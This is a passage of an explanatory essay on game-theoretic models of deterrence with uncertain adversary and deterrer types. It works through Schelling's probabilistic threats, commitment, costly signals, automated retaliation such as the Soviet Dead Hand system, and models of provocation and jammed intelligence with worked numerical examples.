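Zagare calls this the deterrence threshold. It is Ellsberg's critical risk with the chance of retaliation replaced by the chance that the deterrer is Hard. With the payoffs of an exposed adversary (W = 1, S = 0, C = −1000), it is 1/1001. Unless h exactly equals the threshold, the game has one equilibrium, in which the challenger attacks if h is below the threshold and does not attack if h is above it.

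Making peace more attractive also lowers the threshold. If the exposed adversary got 0.5 from holding back instead of 0, the threshold would be half as high, at about 1 in 2,000. If sanctions or other pressure lowered that payoff to −1, the threshold would double from its original level to about 1 in 500. Zagare warns that coercive policies can backfire in this way, and faults the deterrence literature for focusing on the costs of conflict and neglecting how an opponent values the status quo.

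When uncertainty about the adversary's type makes a threat of retaliation ineffective, uncertainty about the deterrer's resolve can make it effective again. In the earlier example with p = 1/4, b = 2 and k = 1, every adversary attacks. Suppose that 1 deterrer in 500 is vengeful enough to retaliate against any attacker, protected or not, and that adversaries cannot tell which deterrers these are. An exposed adversary that attacks then gets at most 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−1000), or about −1, so it does not attack. The attack rate falls from 100 percent to 75 percent.

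Ordinary deterrers still never retaliate, since all the remaining attackers are protected, but their average payoff rises from −1 to −0.75 because the vengeful minority deters exposed adversaries. This minority is enough only because an exposed adversary would lose so much from retaliation. If the adversary lost only 10, at least 1 deterrer in 11 would have to be vengeful. Adversaries must also believe that vengeful deterrers exist.

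It is an empirical question what makes an adversary think a deterrer is Hard. Zagare cites political scientist Vesna Danilovic's study of states trying to protect their allies. It found that a state's stake in the region predicted success far better than the coercive bargaining tactics that Thomas Schelling and others recommended. That fits the model, because a state that loses more by conceding has more reason to fight.

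### Doubt on both sides

In *Asymmetric Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (1993) give both players private information. Each is either Hard or Soft and knows only its own type. The challenger may accept the status quo or start a crisis. If it starts one, the defender capitulates or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger must back down or fight.

*Implications of Perfect Deterrence Theory for South Korea* (Kim, 2020) sets out the five equilibria of the version in Zagare and Kilgour's book, with North Korea as the challenger and South Korea as the defender. Slantchev's payoffs fit this game and give critical values of 1/2, 10/11 and 0.8.

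| Chance that the defender is Hard | Chance that the challenger is Hard | Equilibrium | Who challenges, and who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10/11 | Any | Certain Deterrence | Nobody challenges |
| 1/2 to 10/11 | Any | Separating | Hard challengers challenge; only Hard defenders resist |
| Below 1/2 | Below 0.8 | Bluff | Hard challengers always challenge and Soft ones sometimes do; Hard defenders always resist and Soft ones sometimes do |
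| Below 1/2 | At least 0.8 | Attack | All challengers challenge; only Hard defenders resist |
| Below 10/11 | Any | Steadfast Deterrence | Nobody challenges, because even a Soft defender might resist |

Slantchev's game is the special case in which everyone knows that the defender is Soft. Its two main solutions are the Bluff and Attack equilibria. Steadfast Deterrence overlaps with the three equilibria above it in the table. It requires the defender to doubt, after a challenge, that the challenger is Hard. Slantchev dismisses this equilibrium in his game as threatening with beliefs, and an analyst who agrees with him would not count on it to keep the peace.

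Zagare's game, in which both players' types are known, shows why the challenger's type matters. If a Soft challenger would back down when resisted, even a Soft defender can safely resist, because it will not have to fight. The challenger foresees this and leaves the status quo alone, so deterrence succeeds although neither side's threat is credible. Zagare concludes that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence.

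In *Generalized Mutual Deterrence Game*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) study two players that can each attack. Each player likes winning best and the status quo second, and prefers conflict to losing only if it is Hard. They find ten equilibria, which Kim tabulates. In the most peaceful one, neither player attacks. This equilibrium exists if each player thinks the other is likely enough to be Hard, but an equilibrium in which Hard players sometimes attack exists under exactly the same conditions.

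When both sides have low credibility, Soft players sometimes attack because always holding back would reveal that they are Soft and invite exploitation. Zagare and Kilgour warn that a crisis could begin this way "as a purely defensive measure", even though neither side wants the conflict that might follow. In the deterrence game, only exposed adversaries ever hold back, so holding back proves that retaliation would hurt them. An exposed adversary that expected to meet the same deterrer again would therefore have a similar motive to attack.

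These models do not include a protected type. Zagare and Kilgour assume throughout that both sides' threats are capable, so even a Hard challenger prefers the status quo to war. It will fight if resisted, but a high enough chance of resistance keeps it from attacking. A protected adversary attacks however likely retaliation is, so the models' equilibria in which nobody attacks have no counterpart in the game here.

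Kim's main example involves both kinds of doubt. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. Kim attributes the attack to a North Korean midget submarine, which escaped and left South Korea with no clear target. Eight months later North Korea fired about 170 shells at the island of Yeonpyeong, and South Korea fired 80 back. Kim argues that South Korea's failure to retaliate for the sinking had eroded its credibility and encouraged the shelling.

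One sequence of events cannot establish that, but the single-attack game does leave out a drawback of not retaliating. Letting an attack pass can be the right response when there is nothing to hit, but an adversary watching from outside may not be able to tell why the deterrer held back. A strike might have been wasted, or the deterrer might never have struck at all.

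## Committing, signalling or defending instead

A deterrer that waits until after an attack to decide whether to retaliate may find that retaliation is no longer in its interest, and its adversaries can foresee this. It can avoid the problem by committing, which means fixing its choice before the adversary moves, letting the adversary see that choice, and giving up the power to change it.

### Moving first

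In the same two matrices with k = 1 and p = 1/4, when both sides chose at the same time, the deterrer bluffed, both types attacked, and the deterrer got −1. If it instead publicly commits to retaliating against any attack, the exposed type holds back and the protected type attacks, so the deterrer gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1.25. The commitment makes its threat fully credible but leaves it worse off, because three times out of four it must carry out a strike that achieves nothing.

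It does better by committing to odds. Suppose it hands the decision to a device that answers an attack with retaliation one time in 1,000, and shows the adversary how the device works. The exposed type is then exactly indifferent. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent player does what the committed player prefers, since slightly higher odds would settle the matter anyway. The exposed type therefore holds back, and the deterrer gets

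0.25 × 0.001 + 0.75 × (−1.001) = −0.7505.

The −1.001 is the deterrer's payoff against the protected type. The attack lowers that payoff by 1, and one time in 1,000 a wasted strike lowers it by another 1. A deterrer that wants a safety margin can commit to striking back 1 time in 100 and still get −0.755.

For any probability of retaliation r of at least 1/1000, the deterrer's payoff is

−(1 − p) + r[p − (1 − p)k].

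The first term is the damage from protected adversaries, which no threat of retaliation prevents. The bracket is the margin that determined the outcome of the simultaneous game. If p is above the prior threshold p* = k/(1 + k), the bracket is positive, the payoff rises with r, and certain retaliation is the best commitment. If p is below p*, the payoff falls as r rises, so the deterrer should choose the smallest probability that still deters the exposed type. If r is below 1/1000, the exposed type attacks too, and the deterrer can do no better than −1.

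| Deterrer's payoff at p = 1/4 | Simultaneous choice | Commits to certain retaliation | Commits to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | −0.5, −0.75 or −1, depending on the equilibrium | −0.5 | −0.7498 |
| k = 1 | −1 | −1.25 | −0.7505 |
| k = 9 | −1 | −7.25 | −0.7565 |
| k = 999 | −1 | −749.75 | −1.499 |

In the last row, wasted retaliation brings the full catastrophe, and even one such strike in 1,000 does too much harm. Committing to the smallest probability of retaliation that deters gives a better payoff than −1 only if k is below 1001p/(1 − p), which is about 334 at this prior. In the simultaneous game, deterrence at that prior failed once k passed 1/3.

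The payoff from commitment also barely depends on the doubtful assumption that unused resolve is worth 1 to the deterrer. If unused resolve is worth nothing, the payoff from the 1-in-1,000 commitment falls only from −0.7505 to −0.75075.

Above the threshold, simultaneous play has several equilibria, and the deterrer gains because a visible commitment to retaliate eliminates all but the firm one. Slantchev analyses a similar case in which two sides each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the mixed equilibrium, each side escalates with probability 1/5 and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one side can first "burn its bridges", making it impossible to back down, it gets 1 because the other side gives way.

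### Schelling's fractional threat

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this trade-off in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), before Harsanyi introduced types. He considers a threat against someone who gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying without punishment and −X by defying and being punished. The threat works only if the probability of punishment is at least 1/(1 + X), this person's critical risk, which is 1/1001 for X = 1000. The figure in Vonk's game is 1/1000 because its exposed adversary also loses something by giving way to a real threat.

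Schelling then allows the threat to fail with some probability P, whatever its size. In one interpretation, some burglars steal for money and respond to threats, while others steal for fun and cannot be deterred. These are the exposed and protected types, so P = 1 − p. Suppose the threatener gets 1 if the other side complies, 0 if it defies and goes unpunished, and −Y if it defies and is punished. The threat is then worth making only if the probability of punishment is below (1 − P)/(PY). With P = 3/4 and Y = 1, this limit is 1/3. Threatening certain punishment is therefore worse than making no threat, but threatening punishment with any probability between 1/1001 and 1/3 is better.

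The lottery is useful because the punishment cannot be made smaller. Schelling shows that a proportionately smaller punishment, carried out for certain, would deter equally well. A deterrer that could deliver a mild strike would not need a lottery, but one whose only weapon is catastrophic can reduce its threat only by making the strike less likely. Schelling also notes that the formula assumes people do not vary gradually in how much they fear punishment. If they do, a higher probability deters more of them, and the smallest probability that deters some burglars may no longer be the best.

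It is harder to see how a government would arrange such odds. If it threatens that it "may" retaliate, it admits that it has kept the choice, and an adversary can guess how it will choose. Schelling's answer is the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision lies partly outside the threatener's control. A limited war works this way because accidents, panic or misread intentions could turn it into a general war that neither side wants. Schelling compares Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so the danger of detonation grows as the enemy crosses more of them. Crossing one safely does not prove the threat empty, because each further wire carries its own risk.

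### Cuba and the control of risk

Formal accounts of the Cuban missile crisis disagree about whether the American threat had to involve chance. In a simplified model by Slantchev, it does not. If the United States attacks the missile sites, the Soviet Union prefers to fight back, and each side gets a payoff of −10. If the United States blockades the island instead, the Soviet Union has to take the last step before war, because the Americans will fight if it runs the blockade. Knowing this, it stays away, and the United States gets a payoff of 2.

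Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, argue that a threat certain to be carried out would have been too large for the Cuban missile crisis. Neither leader knew the other's payoffs or could be sure that subordinates would follow orders, so Kennedy had to consider what he would lose by carrying out the threat. They model the crisis as a thirteen-day game of Chicken. On each day either side may concede, and if neither does, catastrophe strikes with a probability that rises from 1 percent on the first day to certainty on the last. A side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding. Each side privately knows its own loss from catastrophe, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A side whose loss would be below 1 never concedes. The others concede as the danger grows, starting with those that would lose most from catastrophe.

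With these numbers, the cumulative chance of disaster over the thirteen days is close to 60 percent. Dixit and colleagues call their inputs informed guesses and report similar results when they vary the upper limit on the cost of catastrophe from 5 to 20. The total depends heavily on the daily risks, which rest largely on Kennedy's remarks and on what historians now know about the last two days. So the model is better evidence that small daily risks can add up quickly than of how close the world came to war.

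The crisis also shows how hard it is to choose odds of 1 in 1,000 and keep to them. Daniel Ellsberg, who had devised the critical risk two years earlier, served on a working group during the crisis. According to Dixit and colleagues, Ellsberg and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kennedy reportedly thought it was between one in three and even. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because the leaders had lost more control than junior staff knew. For example, the officers of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know it carried.

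Large errors of this kind do little harm in the deterrence game. At p = 1/4 and k = 1, the deterrer gets more than −1 by committing to any probability of retaliation between 1/1000 and 1/2. This is because retaliation can only follow an attack, and the only adversaries that attack are those against whom retaliating lowers the deterrer's payoff by just 1. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, both sides were in danger for as long as neither gave way.

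### If the adversary does not see or believe the commitment

According to Slantchev, a commitment works only if the adversary can observe it and the deterrer cannot reverse it. An exposed adversary that fails to notice the commitment, or takes it for a bluff, will attack. A deterrer committed to always retaliating then gets −1000, while one committed to retaliating one time in 1,000 gets about −2 on average.

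This makes a small chance of retaliation attractive even where the formula favours certainty. At p = 3/4 and k = 1, committing to certain retaliation gives the deterrer 0.25 and committing to 1 in 1,000 gives it −0.2495. But certain retaliation is the better choice only if the deterrer is more than 99.9 percent sure that an exposed adversary will believe the commitment. Even at p = 1/4, the small commitment beats −1 if an exposed adversary believes it slightly more than half the time.

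An adversary may also deliberately avoid learning of the commitment, as people do when they ignore a call from someone demanding, or it may commit itself first. If each side rushes to commit before the other, both may end up committed to a war that neither wants. Slantchev's example is July 1914, when military plans turned mobilisation into a commitment. Germany's plan called for a surprise attack on Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise, which left its leaders almost no time to turn back.

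Even a commitment that everyone sees and believes does not stop the protected type, so at p = 1/4 three quarters of adversaries still attack.

### Handing retaliation to a machine

Removing people from the decision is the most literal way to make retaliation irreversible. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to search for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, who still had to make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a fully automated system would make threats more credible, because a computer would not factor in the ruinous consequences of carrying them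 out unless programmed to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that a computer would. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 percentage points and the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 percent. The other two experiments, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament, also gave some support, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence across the three somewhat inconsistent.

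The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which is what a real adversary would find hardest to determine. The experiments therefore measure the effect of an automated threat that people already believe. They do not test how easily a state could convince anyone that it had built such a machine and would not override it.

In the deterrence game, a machine of this kind commits the deterrer to certain retaliation, which at p = 1/4 and k = 1 is worse than no commitment. A machine could in principle keep to odds of 1 in 1,000 more reliably than a government, but it could also fire when no one has attacked. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

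Schelling assumes that being ready to punish also creates a risk of punishing by accident, which he treats as a fixed fraction of the chance of deliberate punishment. Suppose the fraction is 1/10 in the deterrence game. An exposed adversary then runs a small risk of destruction even if it holds back, so the smallest effective probability rises from 1/1000 to about 1/900. Accidents reduce the deterrer's gain from committing, which was 0.25, by about 0.03. If the fraction were 1, holding back would give the adversary no protection, so the threat could not deter it however likely punishment was. Dixit and colleagues make the same point about Cuba, where the Soviet Union would have gained nothing by withdrawing its missiles if Kennedy could not restrain the generals who still wanted to attack.

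### Making the attack fail

All these threats rely on punishment. The alternative, which Schwartz and Horowitz call denial, is to convince the adversary that its attack will fail. Suppose the deterrer can build a visible defence that stops every attack, and that a failed attack leaves the attacker worse off than not attacking. Neither type then has a reason to attack, and the deterrer gets 0 without making any threat. Its best commitment gave it −0.7505, so the defence is worth building if it lowers the deterrer's payoff by at most 0.7505. A deterrer that cannot commit gets −1, so its limit is 1.

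Nearly all of this value comes from the protected type, the adversary that retaliation cannot hurt. Its attack does damage of 1 and the probability of facing it is 1 − p, so if unused resolve is worth nothing, the defence is worth about 1 − p, or about 0.25 at p = 3/4. With Vonk's payoff of 1 for unused resolve, a committed deterrer at that prior would get 0.25 from its threat and would not buy a defence at any price. The choice between punishment and defence therefore depends heavily on a payoff that is hard to justify.

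Real defences stop only some attacks. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to a protected adversary, a failed one is worth −c, and the defence stops a share d of attacks. The adversary holds back if d is above 1/(1 + c). If a failure is as bad for the adversary as a success is good (c = 1), the defence needs to stop just over half of all attacks. If failure carries no penalty (c = 0), as is nearly true for a saboteur who can try again unnoticed, the adversary attacks anyway. A defence that stops half of these attacks still prevents half the damage to the deterrer, or 0.375 at p = 1/4. Unlike a threat, it does so even if the adversary does not know it exists.

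Sawada and colleagues observe that a state almost sure to win may need nothing else to deter, but that each further improvement in defence eventually adds less than it costs. A state that builds defences also looks to its rivals like the protected type. The superpowers agreed during the Cold War to forgo most missile defences. Slantchev explains that a state whose cities are vulnerable is unlikely to strike first in a crisis, which gives the other side less reason to strike first out of fear.

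### Sunk costs and tied hands

A deterrer that would rather fight than concede needs only to prove its resolve, not to commit itself. Claiming to be resolved does not prove it, because a bluffer would make the same claim.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it pays in advance whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it takes a step that will hurt it only if it fails to follow through, typically a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the east of the alliance, and its secretary general said this was to leave Moscow no room for misunderstanding. The money spent on the deployment was a sunk cost, and the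 public statement tied NATO's hands.

A sunk cost cannot help the deterrer with k = 1 and p = 1/4. No version of that deterrer wants to retaliate, so spending money would reveal nothing. A large enough audience cost could make it retaliate, but it would then get −1.25, the same payoff as from committing to certain retaliation.

Sawada and colleagues compare the two signals when each side is uncertain about the other. A defender holds something that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows whether it is resolved or unresolved, like the Hard and Soft defenders described earlier. The defender, in turn, doesn't know how much the challenger wants the prize. The challenger sees the defender's signal and decides whether to attack, and the defender moves last.

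In one of their numerical examples, a resolved defender values the prize at 3 and an unresolved one at 0.8. The defender wins a war 60 percent of the time, and war costs it 1.5. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to a resolved defender and −1.02 to an unresolved one, while conceding is worth 0 to both. War costs the challenger 0.4. A challenger that values the prize at v and is sure the defender will fight expects 0.4v − 0.4 from attacking, so it attacks only if v is above 1. Challengers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, so a third of them attack even a defender that is certain to fight. These challengers, whom Sawada and colleagues call undeterrable, correspond to the protected type here.

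Suppose resolved defenders spend money on a signal and unresolved ones do not. An unresolved defender that copied the signal would keep the prize two thirds of the time, which is worth 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533, so resolved defenders must spend at least that much to discourage copying. Challengers then know which type they face. All challengers attack an unresolved defender, which concedes, but only undeterrable challengers attack a resolved defender, which fights. If half the defenders are resolved, the chance of war is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 6. Better signals cannot lower this figure, because each war begins with a challenger that already knows the defender will fight.

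If audience costs can reach 1.02, an unresolved defender can use them to commit itself to fighting. This deters two thirds of challengers and brings war with the rest, for an average payoff of 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02 = 0.19, which is better than conceding every time. Every defender then fights if challenged, which doubles the chance of war to 1 in 3.

Suppose instead that audience costs can be no higher than 0.6. An unresolved defender can no longer commit itself to fighting, but it can bluff, and in equilibrium it does so two ninths of the time. Challengers that see the signal know it may be a bluff, so some that a known fighter would have deterred now attack. When these challengers face a resolved defender, war follows. The chance of war is 2 in 7.

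| Signal, with half of defenders resolved | Who sends it | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, no rule fixed in advance | Resolved only, at a cost of 0.533 | 17% | 0.78 |
| Money, rule fixed in advance | One type only, at a cost of 0.1 | 17% | 1.00 |
| Audience cost of at most 0.6 | Resolved always, unresolved sometimes | 29% | 0.73 |
| Audience cost of 1.02 or more | Both | 33% | 1.15 |

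The defender prefers the signal that makes war most likely, because locking itself in also deters more challengers. Large audience costs do not always have this effect. If challengers' values run up to 2.5, 60 percent are undeterrable and an unresolved defender would lose by binding itself. Only resolved defenders then create audience costs, and war is as likely as with sunk costs. It is doubtful that governments can create audience costs this large. Sawada and colleagues cite Snyder and Borghard, among others, for evidence that large audience costs are rare.

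### Fixing the signalling rule in advance

The second row of the table is Sawada and colleagues' own proposal. The defender commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which signal it will send if it turns out to be resolved and which if it does not, but does not commit it to fight. Since the rule prevents an unresolved defender from copying the signal, the signal no longer requires a large outlay. It only has to be visible, so the defender can use the smallest outlay available, which is 0.1 in the example.

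The rule can also reverse the usual meaning of spending. If resolved defenders are the more common type, average spending is lower when they do nothing and the unresolved ones spend, so a costly show of force means that the defender will concede. At a 90 percent chance of being resolved, the defender would spend 0.01 on average under this reversed rule, compared with 0.48 without a rule.

Sawada and colleagues suggest binding a government to such a rule through legislation or automated systems. They point to existing plans that tie visible measures to a level of danger, such as the American DEFCON alert scale. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in the alert, but also complained that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An automated system could issue warnings that trigger costly preparations,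 or fire off ammunition without hurting anyone, but it would have no control over whether to fight.

These precedents support only part of the proposal. An alert scale responds to what an enemy does, which officials and outsiders can at least partly check. The rule has to respond to how much the government values what is at stake, and the government, which is the main source of that information, has a strong incentive to lie. Under the reversed rule, an unresolved defender loses 0.1, reveals its weakness and concedes. If it stayed quiet, it would pass as resolved and have an expected payoff of 0.533. Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the case in which a defender can alter its plan or interfere with the algorithm. If challengers suspect that it can, quiet no longer proves resolve, and it may again need signals that an unresolved defender would lose too much by imitating.

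## More types, and computing the answer

Real adversaries vary more than two types allow. Some are only partly exposed, some would welcome a retaliatory strike, and some can hide what they have done from the deterrer. The analyst can handle them all by giving each type its own matrix and probability. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, give a theorem that guarantees at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, for any finite number of types. Finding an equilibrium is harder, and with a dozen types and several actions each, it takes a computer and a well-chosen algorithm.

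### Degrees of exposure

We can replace the two types with a scale of exposure, λ, which runs from 0, for an adversary that retaliation cannot hurt, to 1, for one that it would ruin. An adversary that attacks and suffers retaliation gets −1000λ, and its other payoffs stay the same. In the two-type game, an adversary whose payoff after retaliation was −L attacked if the chance of retaliation, r, was below 1/L. Here L is 1000λ, so an adversary attacks if λ is below 1/(1000r).

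| Chance of retaliation r | Adversaries that attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All with λ below 1 |
| 1 in 100 | Those with λ below 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | Those with λ below 0.01 |
| Certain | Those with λ below 0.001 |

When there were only two types, with p = 1/4 and k = 1, the deterrer's best commitment was to retaliate 1 time in 1,000, which gave it a payoff of −0.7505. Suppose instead that three quarters of adversaries are still fully protected, but the exposure of the remaining quarter is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the deterrer's extra loss from answering an attack rises linearly from 1 when λ = 0 to 999 when λ = 1.

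Odds of 1 in 1,000 now deter almost nobody. The deterrer gets −1.126, which is worse than the −1 it would get by never retaliating. For any r of at least 1/1000, its payoff is about

−0.7505 − 0.5r − 0.000375/r.

The 0.5r term is the net loss from wasted strikes on protected adversaries, and the last term comes from partly exposed adversaries that still attack. The payoff is highest, at −0.778, when r = 0.027, or about 1 in 37. About 4 percent of the partly exposed group then attack. Schelling's warning about people who vary gradually in their fear of punishment matters a good deal here, because such variation makes the best threat 27 times as likely to be carried out.

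Adversaries can also differ in whether they want to attack at all. In Aambø's model, one type would most like to attack and escape the consequences, and the other would rather keep the peace. If an analyst adds a peaceful type to the deterrence game, the payoff of 1 for unused resolve should not apply against it. A peaceful adversary would hold back anyway, so the deterrer should get the same payoff whether or not the deterrer is resolved. Suppose half of all adversaries are peaceful, an eighth are exposed and three eighths are protected. If the deterrer got 1 for being resolved against the peaceful half, retaliating would look better than bluffing by 0.25. Without that payoff, bluffing is better by 0.25.

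### An adversary that gains from being hit

A provoker attacks hoping to be struck. It gets 2 if the deterrer retaliates, and the deterrer gets −3, because the strike does no good and also helps the adversary.

| Provoker | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −3, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Attacking is the provoker's dominant action, as it is for the protected type. Let p be the share of exposed adversaries, s the share of protected ones and v the share of provokers, and let k = 1 as before. If exposed adversaries hold back, retaliating instead of bluffing gains the deterrer 1 against each of them, loses it 1 against each protected adversary and loses it 2 against each provoker. The deterrer is therefore willing to retaliate only if

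p ≥ s + 2v.

At p = 0.55 with no provokers, s is 0.45 and the condition holds, so a threat can deter the exposed majority. If 0.15 of the adversaries change from protected to provokers, the right-hand side becomes 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and the condition fails. The deterrer bluffs, the exposed adversaries attack as well, and the attack rate rises from 45 to 100 percent, even though the number of adversaries that retaliation would hurt has not changed.

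The prior threshold from the two-type game still gives the right answer if k is the average loss against the adversaries that always attack. Here k is 0.60/0.45 = 4/3, so the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.571. Averaging over protected adversaries and provokers is safe because they behave identically, whereas exposed and protected adversaries do not.

Provokers also make signs of weakness harder to interpret. An exposed adversary wants to look protected, but a provoker wants to look exposed, because its payoff is 2 against a firm deterrer and only 1 against a bluffing one. It might therefore leave a valuable site undefended. Merely claiming to be vulnerable would not work, because if the claim brought retaliation, exposed adversaries would never make it, and the deterrer would conclude that anyone who did was a provoker.

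### Weak groups and closed facilities

*Proportional use of force in counter-terrorism* (Jelnov, 2015) models a government facing a terrorist organisation that may be weak or strong. Only the organisation knows which. After an attack, the government chooses a weak or a strong response. A weak response destroys a weak organisation but not a strong one. A strong response destroys either, but against a weak organisation it counts as excessive force, the worst outcome for the government and the best for the organisation.

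Unlike the provoker above, the weak organisation attacks only if an overreaction is likely enough, because a measured response is its worst outcome. To deter both types, the government must choose a measured response often enough that attacking isn't worthwhile for the weak type, but rarely enough that it is too risky for the strong one. Suppose each side's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, attacking and surviving is worth 0.8 to a strong organisation, and not attacking is worth 0.5 to either type. A chance of a measured response between 50 and 62.5 percent then deters both. If not attacking is worth only 0.3, the chance would have to be at least 70 percent to deter the weak type and at most 37.5 percent to deter the strong one, so no policy deters both.

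In that second case, which organisations attack depends on the prior. Suppose a weak response to a strong organisation is worth 0.5 to the government, and there are 50 organisations of each type. All 50 strong ones attack, and so do 25 weak ones. The government responds strongly to 30 percent of attacks, and a third of those responses hit a weak organisation. If more than two thirds of organisations were strong, every weak one would attack and only some strong ones would. Weak organisations want the government to overreact, and it is more likely to do so when it expects a strong enemy.

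Jelnov then adds a judge, such as a court or the international community, that can punish the government but doesn't know the organisation's type. If not attacking is worth little to the organisation and fewer than half of organisations are strong, both types sometimes attack. The judge may then punish a government whose strong response was proportionate. Jelnov selects among the game's several equilibria by assuming that every player makes each possible mistake with the same tiny probability, and the result depends on this assumption.

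Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, apply the idea to a country that may be building a nuclear bomb. It can build in secret, not build, or not build and open its site to prove it. A stronger state then decides whether to attack the site. If the country has no bomb, a cautious type wants to be left alone, but a provocateur would rather be attacked, because an unjustified strike would rally support at home and turn opinion abroad against the attacker.

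In one of their examples, the stronger state gets 1 if there is no bomb and no attack, 0.75 from destroying a real bomb, 0.5 from an unjustified attack and 0 from leaving a bomb alone. A provocateur without a bomb gets 0.15 if attacked and 0.1 if not. For illustration, I assume there are 30 provocateurs and 70 cautious countries, and that a cautious country without a bomb gets only 0.1 if left alone. In equilibrium, 50 cautious countries open their sites and 20 build bombs, while the provocateurs do neither. This leaves 50 closed sites, 20 of them with bombs. The stronger state attacks 90 percent of the closed sites, making 27 unjustified attacks on average.

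The provocateurs succeed because a cautious country with nothing to hide would have opened its site, so a closed site suggests a bomb. Jelnov and colleagues regard Saddam Hussein's behaviour just before the 2003 invasion as consistent with being a provocateur. It is also consistent with the "deterrence by doubt" described earlier, and his refusal to cooperate fully with inspectors is not enough to tell the two apart.

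Better intelligence reduces these mistakes. If the stronger state knows that it faces a provocateur, raising the accuracy of its intelligence from 75 to 90 percent cuts the chance of an unjustified attack from 20 to 9 percent. The provocateur's expected payoff falls too, which gives it a reason to interfere with the intelligence.

### Blinding the deterrer

An adversary may have a hidden ability to conceal an attack rather than to survive retaliation. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) models an adversary that secretly chooses whether to do harm, for example by building a bomb or breaking into a computer network. The deterrer receives a warning or an all-clear, either of which may be wrong, and then decides whether to strike. One of the two types of adversary can jam this intelligence, making the signal no better than a coin toss. The deterrer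 knows only the probability that its adversary can jam.

The adversary likes best to do harm and escape, and likes least to do harm and be hit. The deterrer likes best that nothing happens, then a justified strike, then a mistaken strike, and likes least an unanswered harm. With payoffs from one of the paper's numerical examples and intelligence that is right 90 percent of the time when nobody jams it, the equilibrium depends on the deterrer's prior like this:

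| | 5% chance that the adversary can jam | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that can jam does harm | 100% | 24% |
| Adversary that cannot jam does harm | 4% | 0% |
| Deterrer strikes after a warning | 44% | 83% |
| Deterrer's payoff | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Payoff of an adversary that can jam | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Payoff of an adversary that cannot | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When jamming is unlikely, the deterrer tends to treat a warning as a false alarm, because an adversary that cannot jam rarely dares to do harm. An adversary that can jam takes advantage of this. When jamming is likely, the deterrer strikes after most warnings, which makes both types more careful. Ma and colleagues prove in general that as the deterrer grows more suspicious, it becomes no less aggressive, neither type does harm more often, and no one's payoff rises.

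They attribute the deterrer's loss to its mistaken strikes on innocent adversaries, which here rise from 4 to 7 percent of all cases. The overall chance of harm also rises, from 9 to 12 percent. Each type does less harm than before, but more of the adversaries are now of the type that does harm more often, and this second effect is larger.

Everyone would gain if an adversary could prove it had given up jamming. But once the deterrer believed this, the adversary would do better by continuing to jam. Ma and colleagues mention the criminal group DarkSide, which extorted $4.4 million each from Colonial Pipeline and the chemical distributor Brenntag in 2021. After the United States threatened retaliation, the group announced it was closing, but experts suspected a ruse.

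The result also depends on the adversary knowing the deterrer's estimate of the chance of jamming. In a variant where the deterrer keeps that estimate private, a deterrer that puts the chance at 90 percent gets 0.735, and one that puts it at 10 percent gets 0.611.

### Why many types are hard to compute

An airport has too few security officers to watch everything, and its possible attackers have different goals. Researchers model this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower of unknown type observes the probabilities and picks its best response. In a security game, which is a version of this model, the leader spreads limited patrols over many targets.

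In *Playing Games for Security* (2008), Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues test their methods on a small case. A patrol visits some of a town's houses in a chosen order. A robber, who knows the probability of each route but not which one the patrol will take that day, picks one house to rob. If that house is on the route, the patrol may catch the robber, and an earlier visit makes capture more likely. Robbers differ in how much they value the contents of each house and how much they mind capture, so each type has its own payoff matrix. A robber who hardly minds capture resembles the protected type.

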